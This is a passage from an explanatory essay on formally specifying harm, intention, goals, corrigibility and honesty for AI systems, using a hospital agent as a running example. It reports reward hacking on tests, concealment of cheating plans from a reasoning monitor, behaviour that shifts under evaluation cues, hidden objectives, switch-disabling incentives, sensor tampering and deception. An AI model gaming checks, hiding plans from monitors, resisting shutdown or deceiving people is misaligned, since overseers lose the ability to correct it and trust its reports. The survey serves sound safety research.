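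Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, deal with preemption by using a more careful definition of causation. They also need a *default utility*, d, which is the level that a person could reasonably expect. An action x that led to the outcome o harms the person if

u(o) < d, and

x, rather than some alternative x′, caused o, rather than some outcome o′ with u(o′) > u(o)

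The test for causation lets the analyst hold some of the actual facts fixed. One of these facts is that the fire destroyed no data, because the disk was already blank. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and imagines that the agent never wiped the disk, the record survives, so the wipe caused the loss.

Richens and colleagues reach the same verdict by leaving out any effect the wipe had through the fire. Someone has to decide which causal paths to leave out, and two of their own examples show how hard that decision would be to automate. In one, a thief steals $1 from Bob, which stops a second thief from stealing $2. In the other, Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The equations are the same in both cases, but by choosing different paths, Richens and colleagues conclude that the first thief harmed Bob and that Alice did not harm him overall. Beckers and colleagues object that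 this freedom lets people tailor the result.

### Failing to help

Definitions of harm also have to exclude mere failures to help. In a standard example, Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so a definition that compares the outcome with every available alternative counts this as harm. Richens and colleagues avoid that result by making "no gift" the default action, while Beckers and colleagues set the default utility to Robin's utility without the clubs.

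The two approaches differ on harder cases, most of which Richens and colleagues devised as objections to their rivals:

| Case | Simple comparison | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent wipes a disk just before a fire | No harm | Harm, if the path through the fire is left out | Harm |
| Batman keeps his golf clubs | Harm | No harm, if the default is no gift | No harm, if the default is having no clubs |
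| Alice keeps a club that would have scared off Bob's robber | Harm | No harm, if the default is no gift | Harm, if the robber's act also counts as harm |
| A thief takes $50 and a friend replaces it | No harm | Harm, if the path through the friend is left out | No harm, if the default is what Bob had before |

In the third case, the default utility has to be higher than the utility of being robbed, or the robber wouldn't count as harming Bob either. Alice's decision then also meets both conditions. Beckers and colleagues give their own counterexample, in which a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula implies no harm. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, and that the right baseline in this case is no treatment.

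The two definitions also give different results for the drugs. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) reports that A harms 16 per cent of patients and B harms 20 per cent, while Richens and colleagues reported zero and 10 per cent. The 16 per cent are patients who die after taking A and would have survived on B (20% × 80%). The 20 per cent are all the patients whom B kills. They include 4 per cent of all patients (20% × 50% × 40%) who would have died whether they took A or had no treatment, so these are cases of preemption. Without them, both figures would be 16 per cent. Richens and colleagues object that medicine normally compares a drug with a placebo, and that A makes no patient worse off than a placebo would.

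### What someone has to supply

Both definitions need a utility function, a default and a causal model. Even the list of possible actions in the model can change the verdict. In one of Beckers and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car finds a stationary car in its path and steers into the safety fence, which injures its passenger, Bob. If the model contains only those two options, the car harmed Bob, but its maker can argue that the harm was justified because hitting the other car would have injured him more. Bob says the car should have alerted him and he would have swerved round the obstacle. If the model includes that third option, and Bob is as good a driver as he claims, the maker loses this defence.

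Beckers and colleagues don't take a side. They think reasonable people can disagree about defaults, and they consider it an advantage that their definition shows exactly where the disagreement lies. That would be useful in a court, which needs only one default, but a theorem about everything an agent will ever do needs a default for every situation the agent might meet. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the default should be a function of the context, but they give no general method for constructing it. Whoever writes that function has to decide in advance what patients are entitled to expect, and that decision is much of what made harm hard to define.

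The calculation can also be slow. Deciding whether an action harmed someone by their definition is at least as hard as the NP-complete problems that slow down network verifiers. They expect this to matter little because models of harm should have few variables. Richens and colleagues disagree, pointing out that even their small drug model has a continuous range of doses, so nobody can check every alternative one by one.

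### Danger needs a threshold

An action can be dangerous without harming anyone. A natural definition is that action a is dangerous if

P(harm of at least size s, given a) > τ

where s is the smallest harm that matters and τ is the highest acceptable probability. This takes all the inputs that harm takes, plus two numbers that mathematics can't supply. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that society could set a *risk curve*, which gives a maximum yearly frequency for harms of each size. A hospital might tolerate one lost record a year, for instance, but the loss of 1,000 records at once only once in 10,000 years.

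When an action puts many people at risk, someone also has to choose how to add up the risks. Beckers and colleagues compare a policy that is certain to harm one known person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm. The expected number of victims is one in both cases, but many people find it worse to single out a victim. One proposal is to apply a weighting function w to each person's probability of harm before adding. For n = 100, the shared risk scores 0.01 with w(p) = p² and 10 with w(p) = √p, while the certain victim scores 1 with either function. Both functions are precisely defined, but they rank the policies in opposite orders. Psychological evidence doesn't settle which to use, because people sometimes ignore small probabilities and sometimes exaggerate them.

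AI companies' categories of danger also need a default to compare against. Under the AI Safety Levels that Anthropic introduced in 2023, as Dalrymple and colleagues describe them, a system reaches the third level if it substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with sources such as search engines and textbooks. Stating this as a theorem would require a number for "substantially" and a date for the search engine, because the same model increases risk less when compared with a better search engine.

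### Measuring side effects

Another approach penalises large or irreversible changes without asking whether they are bad for anyone. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability*. In its simplest form, the penalty is the share of all possible states that the system could have reached from a baseline state but can't reach now.

For example, a hospital with three records, each either present or permanently lost, has eight possible states. While all three records exist, all eight states are reachable. The penalty is the fraction of states that can no longer be reached, so losing one record gives a penalty of 4/8 = 0.5, losing a second raises it to 0.75, and losing the third raises it to 0.875. The measure needs no utility function, and it correctly penalises every loss. But losing the first record adds 0.5 to the penalty and losing the third adds only 0.125, even though the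 third record is just as important to its patient.

The choice of baseline causes problems here too. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop staff from deleting records that the law requires them to delete. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing, the agent may undo what it has achieved. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt, then puts it back so that it breaks as it would have without the agent. They addressed this by updating the baseline at every step. In 2020, Turner and colleagues proposed measuring how much each action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals. Someone has to choose those goals, although random ones worked surprisingly well in small simulated worlds.

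### A trained classifier as the definition

If nobody can write a definition of harm, engineers can train a network c on examples that people have labelled, and use it in the specification:

for every x in X, c(f(x)) < t

Here c scores each output of the system f for harmfulness, and t is the highest score allowed. Like the oracles that researchers use to check language models, c makes some errors, which the theorem doesn't correct.

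Those errors become more common when a system searches for outputs that pass. If 1 per cent of the discharge letters an agent might draft are harmful, and c catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and passes all the others, about one in 10,000 letters that pass is harmful. But the agent might draft letters until n have passed and then send the one it expects patients to rate most highly. If the harmful letters are the ones that promise miracle cures, and the agent expects patients to rate those highest, it sends a harmful letter whenever there is one among the n.

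| Passing drafts to choose from | Chance that the agent sends a harmful letter |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 64% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when governments use them for control. In AI, a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary cases can stop doing so once a system optimises against it.

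Dalrymple and colleagues cite several theoretical studies of this problem. In one, from 2022, Skalse and colleagues called a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true score. They proved that if a system can choose any policy, including random mixtures of policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true score does, or if one of the two scores is the same for every policy.

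A proxy score can rise while the true score falls, even if both scores rank the available plans in the same order. Suppose three plans have true scores of 0, 5 and 10 and proxy scores of 0, 4 and 10. A system that always uses the middle plan gets a proxy score of 4 and a true score of 5. If it switches to using the best plan 45 per cent of the time and the worst plan otherwise, it averages 4.5 on both. This couldn't happen if the system had to pick a single plan. Restricting what a system can do may therefore make an imperfect proxy safe, and Skalse and colleagues proved that useful unhackable proxies always exist for finite sets of policies.

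Their theorem doesn't estimate how much damage to expect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had shown in 2020 that the damage can be unlimited under certain conditions. If the things people value depend on the same limited resources and the proxy omits some of those things, a system that keeps optimising the proxy takes resources away from the omitted ones.

Experiments have found the same pattern in language models. In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large network to play the part of human judges and trained smaller networks to imitate its scores. As they optimised a model harder against the imitation, the large network's score first rose and then fell. When they selected the best of many responses, the large network's score approximately followed

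score = d(α − βd)

where d measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original, and α and β depend on the imitation. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. In practice nobody has access to the true score, so nobody can see where the peak is.

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making the test program exit early. A second model read the first one's written reasoning and flagged plans to cheat. When the team made these flags part of the training score, the model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning and often went on cheating. Later that year, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini rewrote programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so that a model could pass only by violating them. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of one set. Automatic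 gates were effective against the agent that claimed false successes on cryptographic libraries in 2026 because a proof that passes the kernel is what the engineers wanted, whereas passing a harm classifier makes it only probable that a letter is what a doctor wants.

### Testing a definition before proving things about it

The published definitions of harm have mostly been tested on short example stories, and their defenders chose the defaults after reading each story. A fairer test would fix the inputs before anyone sees the cases. For example, one group could specify the utilities, defaults and causal model for hospital discharge letters, and a second group of doctors could then judge whether letters the first group had never seen were harmful.

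The definition wouldn't have to match the doctors' judgment on every letter. Forbidding a harmless letter only makes the agent less useful, so the errors that matter are those where the definition permits a harmful one.

Because of Goodhart's law, the test also has to include a search for such errors. An agent could draft letters that meet the definition and score highly on whatever the real system maximises, and the doctors could count the harmful ones. If they found none in 3,000, they could be 95 per cent confident that the rate of harmful letters was below 0.1 per cent for an agent that searches that hard, but a stronger agent would need a new test. Engineers could prove that the code around the model never requests more than 100 drafts of a letter, but this would not limit how far training had already optimised the model against the definition.

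## Whether goals and intentions can be formally specified

An agent that searches through thousands of drafts can find the rare letter that meets a definition of harmlessness but still hurts the patient. The hospital's managers would worry less if they knew that the agent wasn't trying to write such letters. To prove this, they would need an exact definition of what it means for a system to have a goal, and a way to check whether a particular trained network fits that definition. Researchers have published several definitions, but checking whether a network fits one is harder, because networks with different goals can behave the same way.

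### Intention as commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, defined intention in a logic that has symbols for belief and goals. Slightly simplified, an agent has a *persistent goal* p if

it has the goal that p becomes true, and believes that p isn't true yet, and

it keeps this goal until it believes either that p is true or that p never will be.

An agent intends an action if it has the persistent goal of having knowingly done it. An agent that intends to back up a record therefore tries again if the first attempt fails and stops once it believes the copy exists.

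The definition suits a program that stores its beliefs and goals as entries in a list, because engineers can prove properties of the list. A trained network has only weights, with no such list, and the logic takes "believes" and "has the goal" as given. Someone would have to define both terms for the network before the formula could apply to it.

### Intention as the reason for an action

Later definitions use causal models, as the definitions of harm do. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) say that someone who performs an action intends an outcome, roughly, if they wouldn't have performed the action had it made no difference to that outcome.

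Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turned this idea into a comparison between the policy π that the agent follows and an alternative π′. The agent intends the outcome o if

expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ when o happens anyway

Suppose the hospital's agent wipes an old folder to free disk space, and the folder holds the last copy of a record. The agent's utility is 10 if the disk has free space, minus 1 for the effort of wiping, and doesn't depend on whether the record survives.

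| What happens anyway | Utility of wiping the folder | Utility of leaving it | Did the agent intend this outcome? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9 | 0 | |
| The disk gets free space | 9 | 10 | Yes |
| The record disappears | 9 | 0 | No |

The agent intended to free the space but not to lose the record, even if it knew that wiping the folder would destroy the record. Ward and colleagues aim to capture only what lawyers call direct intent, which leaves out foreseen side effects. A theorem that the agent never intends harm in this sense would also be true of an agent indifferent to patients, and indifference may be the more likely danger. The managers could ask for a broader notion that includes side effects the agent considers almost certain, but then an agent that passes on a true diagnosis would count as intending the patient's distress.

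Sometimes no single outcome is a sufficient reason to act. In one example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and none of these reasons alone would be enough. The full definition therefore considers sets of outcomes and requires that no smaller set would be sufficient. This prevents side effects, such as receiving the charity's newsletter, from counting as intended.

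Ward and colleagues also found a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intending a particular outcome. They give the example of a video app that earns utility whenever its user is watching. The user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the app. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition therefore implies that the app intends only for the user to fall asleep, although the app has no influence over that. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision causes that outcome in its own model of the world.

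The phrase "in its own model" makes intention depend on the agent's beliefs. If a man sets out to murder his uncle and on the way accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be that uncle, he didn't intend this death. Applying the definition to a network therefore requires knowing its beliefs as well as its utilities.

### Definitions that use only behaviour

Nobody can read these directly off a network, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. An experimenter ensures that the outcome will happen whatever the system does, and observes whether the system changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree if the system maximises its expected utility after every possible change to its surroundings, and departs from its usual policy only when it gains by doing so. These are strong assumptions about a trained network.

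Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, used a similar idea to define agents. For them, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. In their example, a mouse on an icy floor heads left or right, and slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Heading right gets the cheese with probability

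0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and heading left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse learns this, it should start heading left. If they then make the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, it should stop responding to changes in the ice. This would show that its position mattered to it only as a means of getting cheese.

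The researchers give an algorithm that uses such experiments to identify which variables are decisions and which are goals. Their proof that the algorithm is correct assumes, among other things, that every agent maximises expected utility in every situation. The proof therefore can't establish that a given network is such an agent.

If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat goes on switching it as before, so under this definition the thermostat isn't an agent, although the thermostat together with its designers is. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues generally don't count a trained network with frozen weights as an agent. They do count the training process that produced it, but the hospital has only the network. A language model might still qualify as an agent, because an experimenter can describe the change in the prompt and the model may respond to the description.

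Agency could also be a matter of degree. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score how well a utility function U predicts what a system does. Let p_β(a) be the probability of action a for a system that pursues U with competence β and is otherwise as random as possible. If there are k possible actions, the score for a single decision is

the highest value, over all β, of the average of log p_β(a) − log(1/k)

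A score of zero means that U predicts the system's behaviour no better than a random guess. Here are some scores for a mouse that sees the cheese on one side and can go left or right:

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score for the goal of getting cheese |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score as one that always finds it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that giving worse-than-random performance a negative score would distinguish the two.

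The score lets the managers write an exact claim, such as "the agent's score for the goal of losing records is below 0.01". But the score depends on which variables they measure. If the agent pursues something they left out, its score may be misleadingly low. If they include too many variables, the score is useless, because every deterministic system gets the highest possible score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. For that reason, scoring a language model on the text it writes is not very informative. The calculation may also be intractable for large systems. The published experiments used a grid of 40 squares.

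### What the tests found in trained systems

CoinRun is a video game in which the player runs to the right and collects a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a system on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin directly in front of the system, it still ran to the end. A version trained with the coin in various places collected it wherever it was. Ward and colleagues conclude that the second system intended to get the coin, and that the coin alone was not a sufficient reason for the first system to run to the end.

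They also tested GPT-4. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call an ambulance. When the user added that one was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, this change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

The method worked less well when Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4. GPT-4 translated them, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised the subject until the user named it, or that naming it changed how GPT-4 balanced being helpful against being harmless.

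On either explanation, the added sentence changed more than the one outcome it was meant to guarantee. A programmer can move a coin in a video game without changing anything else, but an experimenter working with a language model usually has to describe the guaranteed outcome in words, and those words can affect the response in other ways.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. There is always more than one such function. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, they always include the reward function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is equally good when nothing earns a reward.

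Inferring a person's goals from behaviour is harder if the person might be irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. They prove that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies this equation. The proof is one line, because the planner can ignore R and always produce π.

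Suppose a man smokes 20 cigarettes a day:

| How he plans | What he wants |
| --- | --- |
| He always picks the best option | To smoke |
| He always picks the worst option | Not to smoke |
| He follows fixed habits, whatever he wants | Nothing |
| He plans sensibly but gives in to cravings | To quit |

Each row predicts the same 20 cigarettes. Many smokers would choose the last row, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations counts against it. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Any pair of planner and reward has to reproduce the man's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour itself. The fixed-habits explanation is almost exactly that program, while the explanation with cravings needs extra code to describe the cravings. Reversing both the planner and the reward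 takes only two minus signs, so simplicity can't rule out the reversed pair either. This part of the argument isn't fully rigorous, because the length of a program depends on the programming language.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" concludes that inferring what someone wants takes *normative assumptions*, which can't be derived from observed behaviour alone. One might be that people who regret a choice made a mistake. People often agree when they judge one another's irrationality, so they must share many of these assumptions. Engineers could write them into a specification, where they would become part of the trusted base, which a proof relies on without checking. But no physical test could refute an assumption about what regret means, as one could for an assumption about a turnstile's hydraulics.

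Some of this ambiguity is harmless. A system that perfectly maximises R and one that perfectly minimises −R do the same thing in every situation, so it doesn't matter which one the hospital has. The difference matters once someone changes the planner or the reward function without changing the other. If an AI system learns the smoker's reward function and pursues it more effectively than he does, it will either keep him supplied with cigarettes or help him stop, depending on which function it learned. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem which implies that, without assumptions about the planner, whatever the AI does, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

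### Different goals that pass the same tests

A more dangerous ambiguity arises when two systems behave identically in tests and differently afterwards. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, calls this *normative indistinguishability*. The main theorem has three assumptions:

- evaluators see only a finite set of interactions;
- the system can respond to cues that tend to accompany tests;
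- two possible sets of goals lead to the same behaviour in every tested interaction and to different behaviour elsewhere.

No test in that set can therefore tell the two apart. The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, and the result resembles the theorem in *The Alignment Trap* that an unsafe policy can pass any finite set of tests. Santos-Grueiro presents it as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility. The discussion of cues adds an explanation of why more tests of the same kind may not help, since every test that contains the cue produces the same good behaviour.

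A simulation illustrates this. Software agents had to cross a grid that contained lava. In the 1,000 test layouts, the bridge always had guardrails, but in later use it had them only half the time. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, the failure rates were:

| Agent | In tests | In use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes risky shortcuts when guardrails are scarce | 0.008% | 48.381% |

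Santos-Grueiro also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to print one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced real use. On new questions, it chose the correct label every time. When the announcements were reworded, it did so in only 15.9 per cent of 2,880 cases, and about two-thirds of its answers contained neither label. Its behaviour evidently depended on the exact wording. The experiment shows that a model can respond differently when told it is being evaluated, but not that ordinary training is likely to produce such a model.

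The same paper has a more encouraging result. Let I be the amount of information, in natural-log units, that a system's input carries about whether it is in a test, with tests and real use equally common. The probability of any action can then differ between the two by at most

√(2I)

If I = 0.005, the largest possible difference is 10 percentage points. Evaluators can therefore limit the difference by making tests hard to distinguish from real use, whatever the system's goals are. But catastrophes are rare, so a useful limit for them must be much smaller. Keeping the difference below one in a million requires I < 5 × 10⁻¹³, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for an agent that reads emails, files and the time of day.

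### What "shares human values" would have to mean

The statement that a system shares human values looks like an equation:

R(system) = R(people)

A system's behaviour in tests doesn't determine what it pursues outside them, and we can infer people's values from their choices only by making normative assumptions. People also disagree, so someone has to decide whose values the formal specification uses.

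A method that infers values from behaviour can find agreement where there is none if it assumes that everyone plans perfectly. For example, a smoker may have been trying to quit for years while a shopping assistant keeps buying him cigarettes. The method would infer from his smoking that he wants to smoke, and from the purchases that the assistant wants him to smoke, so their values would appear to match.

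The managers could settle for a weaker claim, such as "in each of these 500 cases, a panel of doctors approves the agent's choice". Anyone can check this claim, but it doesn't cover any other cases.

### What interpretability can add

All these results assume that behaviour is the only evidence. Researchers can also examine a network's weights and internal activity, and MacDermott and colleagues think this could eventually show which variables a system pursues, in a way that stays accurate when circumstances change. For example, if one part of a network scored possible outcomes and another selected the outcome with the highest score, the fixed-habits explanation would look wrong. Internal evidence wouldn't distinguish maximising R from minimising −R, but people could settle that by agreeing to define the goal as whatever the network selects for.

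In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The model had learned to exploit the supposed biases of the program that scored its answers. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, and failed. This is good evidence that studying a model's behaviour alone can be insufficient to identify its objective, but it only partly supports interpretability, because searching the training data also helped.

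Later that year, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add type annotations, a kind of optional label, to its code only when it seemed to be in a test. They then shifted the model's internal activity in a direction they had calculated from the model as it was before this training. The adjusted model wrote code as it would in real use, even when the prompt contained a cue for a test. This addresses the problem of cues, at least for a behaviour the researchers trained into the model themselves.

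In 2026, Santos-Grueiro still considered it an open problem to show that an internal feature corresponds to robust alignment rather than a superficial rule. A theorem would require more than a successful experiment. It might state that an internal measurement stays below a threshold for every input in some set. The measurement would be a proxy for an intention, much as a trained classifier is a proxy for harm. If developers trained a model against the measurement, the model might learn to keep it low without changing its plans.

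### Asking only that the system can be switched off

In 2015, Soares and colleagues proposed a more modest requirement that avoids having to specify human values. A system is *corrigible* if it doesn't resist attempts to correct it or shut it down. The researchers wanted a utility function that leads an agent to shut down on command, gives it no reason to prevent or provoke the command, makes it build only successors that also obey, and otherwise has it do its job.

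It is harder than it sounds. Suppose finishing the job is worth 10 to an agent, the staff will press the off switch with probability 0.3, and disabling the switch costs 1. What the agent does depends on how much utility it gets from a shutdown:

| Utility of a shutdown | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Press it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

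If a shutdown is worth nothing, the agent disables the switch, and if it is worth 20, the agent presses the switch itself. The remaining row uses *utility indifference*, which compensates the agent for exactly the value it loses in a shutdown. The agent then gains nothing by changing the chance of a shutdown, but it has no reason to protect the switch either. If cutting the switch's cable made the job worth 10.1, the agent would cut it. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they knew of met all their requirements.

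*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) presents a safety layer that gives an agent an incentive to protect the layer's main parts. The proof covers a large class of "non-hostile universes", which excludes worlds with forces strong enough to break the safety features.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) divides the utility function into five parts, from highest to lowest priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, limiting side effects, and doing the task. It weights them so that no gain on a lower part can make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if the task is worth at most 1 and any disobedience lowers the deference score by at least 0.1, a weight above 10 on deference is enough to outweigh any gain from the task.

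One theorem proves exact corrigibility for a single round of a game in which the AI can act or let a person decide whether to switch it off, and neither sees everything. Another covers many rounds and agents that create other agents. If the system has learned each part with a mean squared error of at most ε and plans almost optimally, this theorem bounds the probability that it breaks any of the safety requirements.

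The mean error can be small even when some errors are large. If ε = 0.0001 over a million equally likely situations, the learned score could be off by 1 in 100 of those situations, where the error would be ten times the gap in the example above. Nayebi acknowledges that learning accurate scores is the main remaining problem, and that the risk now lies in the coverage of the data and the quality of the evaluation.

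Also in 2025, Thornley proposed training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. If such an agent pays 1 to disable the switch, the value of a full-length run falls from 10 to 9, and the agent doesn't count the greater chance of a full-length run as a gain. He proved that an agent with such preferences, under some other conditions, ignores the probability of an early shutdown when choosing what to do.

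Theorems about corrigibility have the form "any agent that maximises this utility function, or has these preferences, accepts shutdown". Corrigibility removes the need to define human values, but before applying one of these theorems to a trained network, engineers would still have to show that the network maximises that function or has those preferences. The network's behaviour alone does not settle this.

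The hospital could leave goals out and require that the agent's process stops within one second of the command. If the switch is outside the model, this is an artefact claim, which engineers can prove in the same way as containment. But the requirement doesn't cover an agent that talks the staff out of pressing the switch. The managers could add that the agent's influence must not make the staff less likely to press it. However, an agent that does good work also gives them fewer reasons to press it, so the rule would forbid good work along with manipulation. Separating the two requires a definition of "manipulation", which is one of the hardest words to define.

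### A test that could settle the dispute

Some researchers think a network's goals are real properties that better tools will measure. Others suspect that talk of goals is only a convenient summary of behaviour. An experiment could help resolve this disagreement if its result were hard for either side to explain away.

One group could use various training methods to produce several hundred networks that pass the same tests but behave differently elsewhere. Before seeing any of the networks, a second group would fix a definition of "goal" and a way of measuring it from a network's internals. They would then use the measurements to predict what each network does in new situations. If the predictions were accurate even for networks trained to defeat the measurement, the definition would be a serious candidate for a specification. Engineers would still need a proof about the measurement that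 covers all relevant inputs. If rival definitions assigned different goals to the same network, and none predicted its behaviour better than a plain record of its past behaviour, a theorem about its goals would have little to describe.

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident, so the collection should include both kinds. The CoinRun system that ran past the coin would be a good start, because nobody intended that behavior and anyone can check the prediction by moving the coin.

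## Whether honesty can be stated for a trained network

If the hospital's agent always answered honestly, the managers could ask it about its goals instead of working them out from its weights. But people use "honest" for several different properties, and a theorem would have to be about one of them.

### Truthful, honest and not deceptive

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, separate whether a system's statements are true from whether the system believes them. They define three properties, each of which has to hold for every statement s:

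- *truthful*: if the system states s, then s is true;
- *honest*: if the system states s, then it believes s;
- *undeluded*: if the system believes s, then s is true.

Suppose a faulty monitor shows that a record is safe when it is gone. If the agent believes the monitor and reports that the record is safe, its report is honest but untruthful. An agent that is both honest and undeluded is always truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true.

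An agent can be truthful and honest and still mislead people. For example, an agent that overwrote every record today could truthfully and honestly say, "I deleted no records today." Ruling this out requires a claim about *deception*, which means intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. A theorem about truthfulness needs a standard of truth, one about honesty needs a definition of belief, and one about deception needs definitions of both belief and intention.

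Evans and colleagues recommend truthfulness as the main standard because people can check it without knowing what a system believes. Since nobody knows every truth, they would forbid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when AI systems of the time should have been able to recognize this. Someone has to decide what likelihood is unacceptable and what a system should be able to recognize.

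They also explain why a rule about honesty alone could fail. A developer could evade it by building a system so opaque that nobody can say what it believes. A network of AI systems might state a falsehood that none of its parts disbelieves, as a company can mislead the public through a spokesperson who doesn't know the facts. And if training rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, the system may come to believe the falsehood. For example, a drug company's chatbot could come to believe that the company's drug has no side effects.

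### Deception in a small game

Francis Ward and colleagues published an exact definition of deception in 2023. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it and apply it to two games. A player S deceives a player T about a statement φ if

- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes φ, and φ is false;
- S does not believe φ.

The definition of intention is similar to Ward's later one. S intends an outcome when S would be content to act differently if that outcome were guaranteed. Belief also depends only on behaviour. A player believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would have acted differently after observing that φ is false.

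In one of the games, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a rival who sees this decides whether to attack. The rival wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. If the signaller always defends, the rival does best to attack only after a retreat. A weak signaller's payoffs are then:

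| What the rival does | Signaller defends | Signaller retreats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks only after a retreat | 2 | 1 |
| Never attacks | 2 | 3 |

The weak signaller defends, but it would retreat if the rival were certain not to attack, so it intends to prevent the attack. The rival doesn't attack, which is how it would act if it had observed that the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak. By the definition, the rival falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

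The remaining clause holds because the signaller defends whether it is strong or weak. Its behaviour doesn't depend on its strength, so by the definition it has no belief about its strength, even though it has just observed it. Similarly, if the hospital's agent wrote "all records are safe" whatever the state of the disks, and did nothing else that depended on them, the definition would imply that it had no belief about the records. The rival's "false belief" is also questionable, because the rival can know that the signaller always defends and correctly put the chance of strength at 90 per cent. It then bets on the likelier possibility and loses one time in ten.

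Still, the definition is exact enough for a program to check. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that decides whether a policy is deceptive by testing every possible setting of the game, and used it during training to reject deceptive policies. In both games the signaller learned the best honest policy. They compared this with a method that removes the signaller's influence on the other player during training. It also prevented deception, but the signaller learned nothing in the game where it could earn something only by influencing the other player's decision. A discharge letter is useful only because it influences the reader, so this second method would not suit the hospital's agent.

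The games have two and six settings, and Sahbane and colleagues warn that exhaustive checking might be intractable for realistic problems. Language models raise a further difficulty because the definition requires an experimenter to make the model "observe" that φ is true or false, usually by saying so in the prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that context easily changes a model's beliefs, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Telling the agent that a record is lost could therefore change its belief, or lead it to play a role, without revealing what it believed before.

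A false statement is weak evidence of deception. A model may make one because it learned a common misconception from its training data or because the statement will mislead someone. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that broad behavioural definitions are useful for classifying risks but too coarse to distinguish these causes.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Researchers could try to bypass the agent's statements by training a second network to report information represented inside the first. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains why this is difficult. A predictor forecasts what cameras will show if someone carries out a plan. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that the footage looks fine even though the outcome is terrible. The predictor may represent the tampering internally because it needs that information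 to forecast the footage. The second network, called a *reporter*, takes the predictor's internal state and answers questions about what really happened.

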